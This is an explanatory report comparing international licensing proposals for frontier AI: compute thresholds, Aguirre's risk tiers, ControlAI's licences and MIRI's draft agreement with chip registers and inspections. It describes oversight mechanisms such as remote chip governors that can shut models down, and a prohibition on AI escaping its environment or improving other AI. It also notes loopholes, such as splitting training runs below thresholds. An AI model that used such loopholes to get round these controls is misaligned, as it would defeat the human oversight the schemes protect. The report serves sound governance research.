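# What international licensing proposals for frontier AI require at each level

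## What a tiered licensing scheme is and the duties it can impose

A tiered licensing scheme for frontier AI sorts training runs, models or data centres into levels and attaches heavier duties to the higher ones. "Frontier" means the largest and most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At the lowest level, a developer usually has no duties to the authorities. As the levels rise, it may have to announce what it is training, then show that the result will be acceptably safe, then wait for permission. Several proposals also include a level at which nobody may train. Other industries have similar rules. Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments in advance. Anyone building a nuclear power plant also has to argue, with evidence, that it is safe.

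*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects the usual reasons for regulating AI internationally rather than leaving each country to regulate its own companies. AI chips come from a global supply chain, so checking compliance probably takes cooperation. Harm from AI can cross borders, and competing states have a motive to skimp on safety.

No international licensing regime exists. Scholefield and colleagues note that many of the international efforts so far rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but neither arrangement comes with enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks'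 *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). President Trump has declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported that November in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The licensing schemes described here are therefore only proposals, and EU and national rules are included only for comparison.

### The parts of a scheme

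Every duty has a trigger, a party that owes it, a time when it is due, and an authority that receives the report or gives consent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes an example from the EU's AI Act. The provider of a general-purpose model (the party) must notify the European Commission (the authority) if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (the trigger).

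Most proposals use training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, as their trigger. This is practical because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas a model's abilities become clear only afterwards. Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter to identify models for the regulator's attention, with closer study of each model determining which precautions it needs. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, and how well it still works is disputed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), whose proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is among the strictest, would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training.

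Other triggers include the speed of a data centre, regardless of what it is running, and the characteristics of the model or the company. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, proposes in its Advanced AI Framework to cover only developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a certain revenue or research budget.

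The duty most often falls on the developer. It can also fall on the compute provider, the company that owns or rents out the chips. The advantage is that the provider sees the work being done and may have no stake in the model. In a treaty, the duty falls on the state. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, a government must report the training runs in its territory to an international technical body and pass any domestic law it needs to find out about them.

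Duties can apply before training, during training, before release, or after release, when the developer must report anything that goes wrong. The timing matters because a check before release comes too late if someone has already stolen the model. This is one of Belfield's reasons for wanting scrutiny before training begins.

Proposals commonly make a national regulator the licensing authority, but some require approval from more than one country, which can be much harder to get. Scher and colleagues would station American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility and let either side withhold approval. Aguirre would require the developer of a system strong in two of his properties to get approval for release from the national authorities in every country where people can use it, so one product might need dozens of approvals.

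### Operations, speeds and chips

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. The number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures how fast a chip or a data centre works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares the total number of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

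Heim and Koessler work through an example with an older Nvidia chip, the A100. It performs 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, which comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Real clusters fall well short of full speed, since chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Scher and colleagues call 50 per cent "realistic but optimistic". The size of a run is then:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of full speed × seconds

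Chips differ in speed, so the proposals often convert them into H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100. Scher and colleagues put one H100 at 989 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. A 10^17 FLOP/s data centre therefore has about 100 H100-equivalents.

An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues use the 8-bit speed to calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, but they define an H100-equivalent by its 16-bit speed, at which the same job takes about 15 days. All running times below assume the 16-bit speed and 50% utilization.

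Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps public databases on AI training, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may exist, because companies do not publish figures for many of their models. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Belfield gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 2 × 10^21 for its predecessor GPT-2. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records, Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s.

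### Two invented runs

It is easier to compare schemes by putting the same cases through each of them. Two invented ones will do.

Run A belongs to a company that has $50 million in yearly revenue and spends $200 million a year on research. The run trains a general model that can carry out long tasks without supervision and performs at the level of a human expert. It uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP and takes about 69 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents at 50 per cent utilisation. A site of that size draws around 10 megawatts, by the conversion in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Run A uses somewhat more compute than GPT-4's training run and about 6 per cent as much as Grok 4's.

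In Run B, a university group trains a modest language model from scratch, using 10^23 FLOP on 64 H100s over about 36 days. Scher and colleagues quote a 2025 price of around $500,000 for 16 chips, so the hardware would cost about $2 million, which is far harder for a university to afford than for a large AI company. Epoch AI places 10^23 FLOP well below the frontier and warns that the actual number of published models above that threshold could easily be four times what it projects.

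| Speed of the cluster | H100-equivalents | Time for Run A's compute | Time for Run B's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 19 years | 23 days |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 1.9 years | 2.3 days |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 69 days | 5.6 hours |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 6.9 days | 33 minutes |

These times are simple arithmetic, and a small job may not spread efficiently over a huge cluster, but they show why some schemes limit computing speed as well as total computation. Run A would take about a day at New Carlisle. Nobody will wait 19 years for it on a small cluster, so a regulator who monitors every cluster above 100 chips has little reason to worry about runs of that size on the rest. Scher and colleagues use this reasoning to limit the size of unmonitored clusters.

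Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements set compute thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Run A exceeds all of them. Run B falls within that range, so the proposals disagree about whether to cover it. It used a hundred times as much compute as the lowest threshold, although hardly anyone would call it a frontier model.

### The duties

Registration means telling an authority about a training run or facility, and the authority has no power to refuse. A licence is consent that a developer must obtain before it acts, and the authority can refuse or later withdraw it. Aguirre's tiers use both. If a planned system is strong in two of his three properties, the developer registers with its national authority and may then begin training. If the system is strong in all three, the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training begins.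 Belfield expects notification to grow into a compulsory risk assessment as models become more capable, and perhaps eventually into pre-approval, so a register may later develop into a licensing scheme.

True licences are uncommon in proposals for international AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the enforcement policies in eight such proposals. Four included approval by an authority before training, and only two included licences for developers or users.

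Compute reporting requires a developer or compute provider to tell an authority how many operations a model or data centre has used. Five of the eight proposals include it. Its main purpose is to expose unregistered training runs, so Belfield wants usage reports from the largest data centres as well as notices from developers. It is harder to establish whether the reports can be trusted and to decide which operations should count towards the total.

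A know-your-customer check, a term from banking, requires the compute provider to establish who is renting a large amount of computing power and for what purpose. If the university group rented its 64 chips from a cloud company, the company would have to run the check, and the researchers would only have to answer its questions. Two of the eight proposals include such checks.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who could otherwise proceed until someone else demonstrated a danger. In Belfield's version, the safety case comes before training and would probably cover the model's expected abilities, its protection against theft and the plans for testing it. Aguirre asks for one before release, when there is a finished model to examine.

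Weight security means protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. The duty can be as light as describing precautions to the government, or as heavy as meeting a fixed standard of defence against foreign intelligence services.

Testing before release means running trials on a finished model to find out whether it can, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer or an outside body, such as a government's AI safety institute, may run the tests. The duty becomes a "release gate" when the regulator can hold back a model that does badly. These tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, according to a statement by the British institute that Scholefield and colleagues cite.

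In an on-site inspection, officials enter a data centre to count the chips, look for tampering and compare what they find with the reports. A challenge inspection is one that a party demands because it suspects a violation. Seven of the eight proposals include inspectors, and six include challenge inspections. These counts probably overstate how common inspections are across all proposals, because Koopmanschap and Barten chose proposals that went into detail about verification and left out those concerned mainly with institutions.

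Some schemes have a compute cap as their top tier, an amount of compute above which nobody may train or run a model, however good the safety case. Caps can have exceptions. Aguirre would allow an international agreement to lift his, and Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions in fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A scheme may also have a monitored tier below the cap, in which developers can train models but must declare each run and let the authority monitor it. Developers in the lowest tier are exempt and need not report their runs to anyone.

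### Four families of proposal

The proposals combine these pieces in four main ways. Graduated schemes, such as Aguirre's, add duties at each level and ban anything above a compute cap. Schemes meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, exempt the smallest training runs, monitor mid-sized ones and ban the largest. A third group leaves the day-to-day regulation of developers to national authorities, while an international body, such as the agency Belfield proposes, sets common standards and checks that countries or facilities meet them. The fourth group, which includes Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, requires no licences but imposes duties of testing, outside evaluation and security on a few large developers, and lets the government block the release of a dangerous model.

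## Schemes that add duties level by level up to a compute cap

In a graduated scheme, a developer's duties grow with the danger of what it is building, up to a compute cap that nobody may exceed. Anthony Aguirre gives the reasoning in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He divides AI development into what governments must prohibit and what they must manage. The prohibition is mainly for superintelligence, AI so far beyond human ability that he thinks nobody could control it. He wants this rule to be as clear as possible because rival states would have to check each other's compliance, and compute is easy to count. For powerful general systems short of superintelligence, which already exist, he expects many grey areas that only a capable regulator can sort out.

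Aguirre thinks a cap would not be enough by itself. Unless governments set it quite low, a developer could stay below it and still build a system that disrupts a whole society. He therefore proposes several levels of duties below the cap.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published his essay in 2025. It had published a similar tiered scheme in October 2023. ControlAI, a campaign group, reaches a comparable result differently, by requiring separate licences for training models, running data centres and building products.

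### The Future of Life Institute's four levels

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 table runs from ASL-1 to ASL-4. ASL stands for "AI Safety Level", Anthropic's term, and the institute based its descriptions of the first three levels on Anthropic's classification.

| Level | Size of run | What the system can do | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No threshold | Nothing that poses a meaningful catastrophic risk (a 2018 language model, a chess program) | Nothing | Nothing |
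| ASL-2 | No threshold | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine | Registration with the developer's national authority | Safety audits by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
| ASL-3 | 10^26 FLOP | Substantially more help with catastrophic misuse than search engines or textbooks give, or low-level autonomy | Approval of a safety plan by the developer's national authority | A numerical bound on the risk of major harm, approved by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
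| ASL-4 | 10^27 FLOP | Potential to do all economically valuable cognitive work at expert level | Approval of a safety plan by an international AI agency | A formal proof that the model meets its specifications, certified by the agency |

The burden of proof shifts to the developer as the levels rise. At ASL-2, officials look for problems themselves by attacking the model, both as a user would and with access to its internal workings. At ASL-3, the developer must quantify the risk, and the authorities decide whether it is low enough. At ASL-4, the developer must prove mathematically that the model is secure, controllable, aligned with human values and robust to malicious use, and that it has a kill switch nobody can remove.

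This table includes no outright cap. But if nobody can supply such a proof, ASL-4 amounts to a ban on release, even for a model whose training plan the agency has approved.

In 2023 the compute thresholds were well above the training compute of existing models such as GPT-4, but Grok 4 would now count as ASL-3 on compute alone. A model also reaches ASL-3 if it counts as a "very capable foundation model" under the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft in 2023. The institute did not specify how compute and ability combine, so it is unclear how a very capable model produced by a small training run would be classified. ASL-2 has no compute threshold, which suggests that ability alone can place a model in a level.

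### Aguirre's five tiers

Aguirre revised the levels in the *Appendixes* to his essay and renamed them "risk tiers", RT-0 to RT-4. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks with little human oversight, or could easily be made to do so. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not trained for, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

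| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depending on risk and use, perhaps a safety case approved by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits, approved by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
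| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan by the developer's national authority | A safety case that guarantees the bound, and specifications that include controllability and a kill switch |
| RT-4 | Over 10^27 FLOP in training, or over 10^20 FLOP/s when running | Ban, until an international agreement lifts the cap | Ban, until an international agreement lifts the cap |

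Aguirre proposes a ban at 10^27 FLOP, where the 2023 table sets its strictest permission requirements. Below that cap, compute no longer determines a system's tier. The international agency also no longer approves individual models. A national authority approves the training plan, even for a system strong in all three properties. Aguirre's table does not say who would approve the release of such a system. The main text leaves room for international bodies that would harmonise standards and might review safety cases.

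The proposal limits running speed separately because a fast system can be dangerous even if it was trained with modest compute. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s would use about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Whether a popular chatbot with many simultaneous users would exceed the limit depends on the proposal's rules for counting compute.

When Aguirre wrote, no known model had reached 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 has since come within a factor of two. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, training compute doubles about every five months, so an undisclosed run may well have passed the cap already.

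Sorting systems by their properties has some odd results. Aguirre's examples list GPT-4 as strong in generality but weak in autonomy and intelligence. That would put it in RT-1, which carries no duties before training, although his separate rules on compute would have required OpenAI to register a run of that size. He lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go, chess and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That would put it in RT-2, which requires registration, a safety case and independent audits. Sorting by properties can also place a system too low. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

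A model's abilities are not known in advance, so a developer may register an RT-2 system and end up with an RT-3 one, by which point it should already have sought approval. The tiers include no procedure for this case.

### How Aguirre's cap would come into force

Aguirre gives an example that begins with the United States acting alone. The executive branch asks every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses chips made there to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It presses other countries to do the same and tells them it may lift the pause if they refuse.

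Within about a year, companies operating in the US would have to register all training runs above 10^25 FLOP with a federal agency. A 2023 executive order set a slightly weaker rule, starting at 10^26 FLOP, but the government later rescinded the order.

Chipmakers would also have to build their products so that any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. The cluster sends the governor data about its activity and requests more computation, and the governor grants a fixed amount. When that runs out, the cluster needs a new permission, so the governor can shut a model down by withholding it. Several governors could share this power, for example by requiring signatures from three out of five. This may be the most useful feature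 for an international scheme, because no single country would control the shutdown.

Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, worth about $5 million. A cluster of that speed would need nearly four months at full capacity to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold for registration.

Next, the United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Whoever holds the chips reports their use to the home government and the new agency, and in a later stage the hardware reports to the agency directly. Export controls keep advanced chips from countries that don't join. The agency and its members agree on limits, which the member states then write into law. They can lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers achieve something close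 to provable safety.

This plan relies heavily on the chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, Aguirre's is the only one without on-site inspectors, and it has no measures for finding hidden data centres. He expects software updates to bring many existing chips into the system, but writes that long-term, robust solutions would need changes to later generations of hardware. Until those changes arrive, a government could try to cheat with older chips.

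Aguirre would start with the courts because regulation is slow. By his count, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Anyone who builds or operates a system strong in all three properties would be strictly liable for the harm it does, so victims would not have to prove fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, face criminal penalties. A developer could claim an exemption, or "safe harbour", by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe, or that it uses little compute. Once regulation exists, developers would qualify for the exemption by complying with it.

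### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that each country turn its AI safety institute into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. ControlAI calls the system "three-tiered", but the licences cover different activities rather than successive levels, and one company might need all three.

A developer needs a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. It must also submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, in line with what companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and procedures for shutting down a system that proves unacceptably risky. The EU's AI Act imposes duties at the same threshold but does not require a licence.

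Cloud companies and data centres need a compute licence if they operate above 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100-equivalents. They must track their hardware and carry out know-your-customer checks. A cluster of that size costs roughly $3 million at 2025 prices. Many businesses and universities could own one without training anything near 10^25 FLOP, so the compute licence would probably cover far more organisations than the training licence. Aguirre's remote permissions start at 10^18 FLOP/s, ten times the compute licence threshold.

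The application licence is for developers who build products on a licensed model. It is meant to catch changes that make an approved model more capable, and approval is automatic when there is no significant gain in capability. Many products run on a few large models, so the regulator's workload would depend on what counts as significant. ControlAI leaves such definitions to a safety board within the regulator. In its version for the United States, ControlAI also wants applicants to declare the product's purpose and economic sector. Otherwise, it argues, a company could develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for one narrow use.

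On top of the licences, ControlAI would prohibit four things whatever the size of the model:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks
- AI without a safety case covering its dangerous capabilities
- AI that escapes its designated environment, or that reaches outside systems in ways the regulator considers unsafe even with permission
- AI that improves or develops other AI

The regulator could revoke a violator's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. (The American version accidentally words the rule on safety cases backwards, so that developers could go ahead only if no such case were possible.)

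The ban on AI that improves other AI would interfere with existing practice. Aguirre observed in 2025 that AI was already contributing more and more to its own development. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's longer plan for addressing the risk of human extinction from AI, includes the same ban. When its authors posted a summary online, one reader objected that the rule would add little safety and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to matter. The authors replied that the full plan applies the ban only to "found systems", those that emerge from mathematical optimisation, and exempts software written by people. A reader then pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system emerge from optimisation. The exemption would therefore help ordinary programmers but do little for AI companies.

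### The caps in *A Narrow Path*

The licences alone do not create an international regime. *A Narrow Path* proposes building one in three phases. Countries first pass laws and create regulators strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They then set up international institutions to keep rivalry between states from collapsing the arrangement. They work on the science of powerful AI under human control only after those institutions are in place. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralised than his own because a single international entity would handle all frontier development. He would endorse it too, but thinks it would require even more political will.

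Koopmanschap and Barten list the plan's caps as 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for speed, with regulation starting at 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s, the same figures as in the licences. If the speed cap applies to each data centre, it is far more restrictive than the training cap, because a site with a maximum speed of 10^19 FLOP/s, running at 50 per cent utilisation, would need more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The data centre at New Carlisle already has about 70 times the speed the cap would allow.

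ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had earlier favoured a much lower limit. In *Taking control* (2023), he and Akash Wasil proposed that an international body leave most AI development alone, regulate it above a "danger threshold" and forbid it above a "moratorium threshold", initially set at 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 had already exceeded that about 20 times over, so the limit would have halted frontier development at once. The later cap of 10^27 FLOP is above every known training run, so today's largest known models would be legal if their developers got the licences.

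### The two invented runs under each scheme

| Scheme | Run A (3 × 10^25 FLOP, expert-level and autonomous) | Run B (10^23 FLOP, university group) |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | ASL-3 or ASL-4 by ability, though its size is below both thresholds | ASL-1, or possibly ASL-2 |
| Aguirre, 2025 | RT-3, with registration of the run and remote permission for the cluster | RT-0 or RT-1, with no duties before training |
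| ControlAI | Training licence, compute licence for the site, application licences for products | No licence |

Run A's classification depends on whether ability alone can trigger a level. It is too small to reach the 2023 table's thresholds, but it can work unsupervised, which is enough for ASL-3. If it can do every kind of paid intellectual work at expert level, it belongs in ASL-4. Its developer might therefore need approval to start training from either one national authority or an international agency.

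Aguirre's tiers give a clearer answer. Run A is RT-3, so the company needs approval before it begins, whatever its size. The company's cluster runs at ten times the speed threshold for remote permissions. The company might still avoid strict liability, even though its system would be among the most heavily regulated in the scheme. Aguirre's safe harbour for small models requires a threshold at least ten times below the caps, so lawmakers could set it as high as 10^26 FLOP for training. Run A would then qualify if it also ran slowly enough.

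Under ControlAI's rules, the company can train the model if it obtains its licences and can make a safety case. A model that matches human experts does not break the ban on surpassing human intelligence, but it comes close enough that the regulator would have to decide how to measure the difference. The cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is exactly at the speed cap in *A Narrow Path*.

Run B could reach ASL-2 because that level is worded broadly. It covers any model that gives instructions for making biological weapons, even if the instructions are too unreliable to use or are available through a search engine. A modest language model might well do this. The university would then have to register the run and submit to audits by the national authorities in every country where people can use the model. If it posted the weights online, that would be practically every country.

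Aguirre's proposal requires nothing of the group before training. A small general-purpose model might count as strong in generality, and the authorities could then ask for a safety case before release. ControlAI's proposal doesn't require the group to have a licence either, because 64 H100s is below its threshold of 100, although a cloud company renting out the chips would usually need one. But the four prohibitions also cover small models. Read literally, the rule on safety cases requires the researchers to have one even for a model that no regulator has asked to see. ControlAI's British version is a little more lenient and bars only systems for which nobody could make a robust safety case.

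### Why the duties rise

The main argument for raising duties level by level is that it keeps them proportionate to risk. In an explainer for the 2025 AI Action Summit, the Future of Life Institute (2025) argues that tiers spare narrow and low-risk systems from onerous requirements while keeping more dangerous ones under human control. A single rule for all systems would be either too strict for Run B or too lax for Run A.

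Aguirre also wants the tiers to change what companies build. The summary of *Keep the Future Human* recommends "Tool AI", systems that can be very capable but lack the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. His tiers reward such designs because a company can move a system down a level by keeping a self-driving system narrow, or by making a highly intelligent general assistant passive so that a person has to direct each step. Strict liability would also encourage these designs, and Aguirre notes that the law already imposes it for transporting explosives and other very hazardous materials.

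Whether companies would respond this way is uncertain. Aguirre says they are pursuing a significant share of the world's $100 trillion in yearly economic output, which they would win by replacing human workers. A passive assistant cannot replace many workers. The duties at RT-3 would have to be expensive enough, or the liability severe enough, to outweigh the potential revenue. This is presumably why he wants executives to be personally at risk.

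Aguirre acknowledges that compute thresholds have weaknesses. As chips get faster, a fixed limit on computing speed covers smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually single chips. Algorithms also improve. Aguirre cites a study which found that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable general models followed the same trend, in five years about 10^25 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^27 today. The agency would have to lower the cap a hundredfold to keep its effect, and the ban would then begin where registration begins now. One reader of *A Narrow Path* considered this the plan's primary weakness, because monitoring large data centres does not stop anyone from finding better algorithms.

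The tiers below Aguirre's cap are less exposed to this problem because they are based on what a system can do. A model trained with little compute is still RT-3 if it is strong in all three properties. Such a model is hard to find, however, because a developer with a small cluster has no remote governor and may not have registered the run. Aguirre defends the cap as a way to gain time, and accepts that compute might one day become largely irrelevant and that governments would then need detailed rules based on risk or capability.

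### National regulators and China's political system

All three schemes leave most decisions to national authorities. In *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critic examines whether this would work in China. The blog post was written for a red-teaming exercise (an organised search for weaknesses) hosted by ControlAI and the research group Apart Research. *A Narrow Path* calls for regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" that could shut down training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. The critic argues that a regulator in China cannot have that independence. Officials might follow the treaty at first, then gradually accept violations such as an under-reported run or a rigged test, until a company was well on its way to superintelligence.

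The evidence comes from other industries. In 2020 China's securities regulator blocked the stock market launch of Ant Group, a financial company, at the last minute. The critic attributes this to pressure from central authorities after Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulation. Local governments pose a different problem, because their officials gain from growth and investment. During a national plan against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, and stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A local government that was proud of its AI company could undermine safety assessments in the same way.

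These cases make the worry credible, though they do not show how Beijing would treat a technology it considered a threat to its own control. The pollution case suggests a remedy. The critic's own model is civil nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside Chinese bodies that belong to Party-led ministries. Those bodies are not independent, but by most accounts the system works. The critic would therefore ask China for competence and transparency, and let outside inspectors make up for the lack of independence.

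ControlAI could adopt that change without giving up much. Its British proposal already places the regulator under a government department, and its American one allows the regulator to remain inside the Department of Commerce. The objection may apply more strongly to Aguirre's tiers, where one national authority approves the training of the most dangerous permitted systems. Foreign authorities have a say only when the developer wants to release the model in their countries, so they have none if a government keeps the model for its own use. The international agency in the 2023 table would have closed that gap.

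The critic worries most that a national government will stop honouring the treaty. China still struggles to make advanced chips at scale, so it has reason to honour a treaty that preserves its access to foreign ones. That reason weakens as China becomes self-sufficient. North Korea stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty until it was able to develop nuclear weapons, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence mattered more to it. The critic adds that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle than China. The proposed remedy for both countries is to build rewards and penalties into the treaty from the start, such as access to chips and a share in the profits of safe AI for members, and sanctions for those that leave.

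## Schemes that monitor small training runs and ban larger ones

Aguirre and ControlAI would cap training at 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of that. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the MIRI limit.

Scher and colleagues want general-purpose AI to stop advancing, possibly for decades, until researchers can make superintelligence safe. They see little use in licensing the most advanced systems, because nobody, including the regulators who would grant the licences, knows how to align them with human values. Their draft agreement of November 2025 defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Under the agreement, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

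The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would receive reports, coordinate monitoring and update the thresholds. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

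### The levels in the draft agreement

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with exceptions for specific uses |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Same as for new models from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP |
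| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Holding AI chips | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | No declaration, but no pooling to evade the limit |
| Holding AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Declared facility, register of chips, continuous verification |

Below 10^22 FLOP, Article IV lets developers train "without oversight or approval" from the technical body. A separate article narrows this exemption by restricting some research at any scale. It covers methods that would make general AI systems significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as better AI chips and ways of training outside monitored facilities. The technical body would sort such research into "controlled" and "banned". A student who tried a banned method on a few chips would break the rules. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

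The developer's government must report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body's staff can examine the data under supervision, and can refuse the run if they don't get enough access. The American and Chinese inspectors then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either side can demand changes or refuse the run. Once training begins, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. Scher and colleagues call 10^22 FLOP the "Monitored Threshold", but runs in this range are in effect licensed, because they need the consent of both governments.

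Developers in this range have to use known methods from an approved list, so a new method in their code is evidence that someone has been doing restricted research. The technical body can also test the finished models, and it can lower the thresholds if models of a given size keep improving despite the research ban.

Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned even if the developer presents a safety case. The only exceptions are for specific uses that the technical body's director-general considers safe, and the United States or China can veto any exception. These exceptions can also make approval the default for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

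The limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training covers models that already exist, because Article II defines post-training to include "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so governments cannot realistically stop people from using them, but governments may be able to stop large modifications. The best general models would then probably be the ones that existed when the agreement took effect.

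Both limits apply to each run separately, and the draft has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could apply for ten rounds of post-training at 10^23 FLOP each, though the inspectors could turn it down. Inspectors would never review a series of runs just below 10^22 FLOP. Lawyers might close this gap by treating the series as a single run, since the definition covers any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer cannot halve its total by using less precise numbers.

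### Duties on anyone with more than 16 chips

Article V applies to a "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would qualify. Chips in different places also count as one cluster if they work on the same job or if the connection between them carries more than 25 gigabits a second.

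Each country has 120 days to find all such clusters, register them and move them into facilities that the technical body can monitor. The register lists the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and the government updates it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires the technical body's approval, and the government must give the body 14 days' notice. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction.

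Verification inside the facility is continuous. Scher and colleagues suggest resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and re-running some declared jobs to check the declarations. The technical body may also restrict the bandwidth between chips, because current training methods need much more of it than running a finished model does. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owners of smaller clusters may have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

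These duties apply whatever the owner uses the chips for. A company that only runs an old chatbot must accept the inspectors, and so must a military data centre, although the draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites.

Article V's 120-day deadline for consolidating clusters looks unrealistic by the proposal's own timetable. Under an appendix, governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to register clusters of between 16 and 100, even though the 120-day deadline also applies to these.

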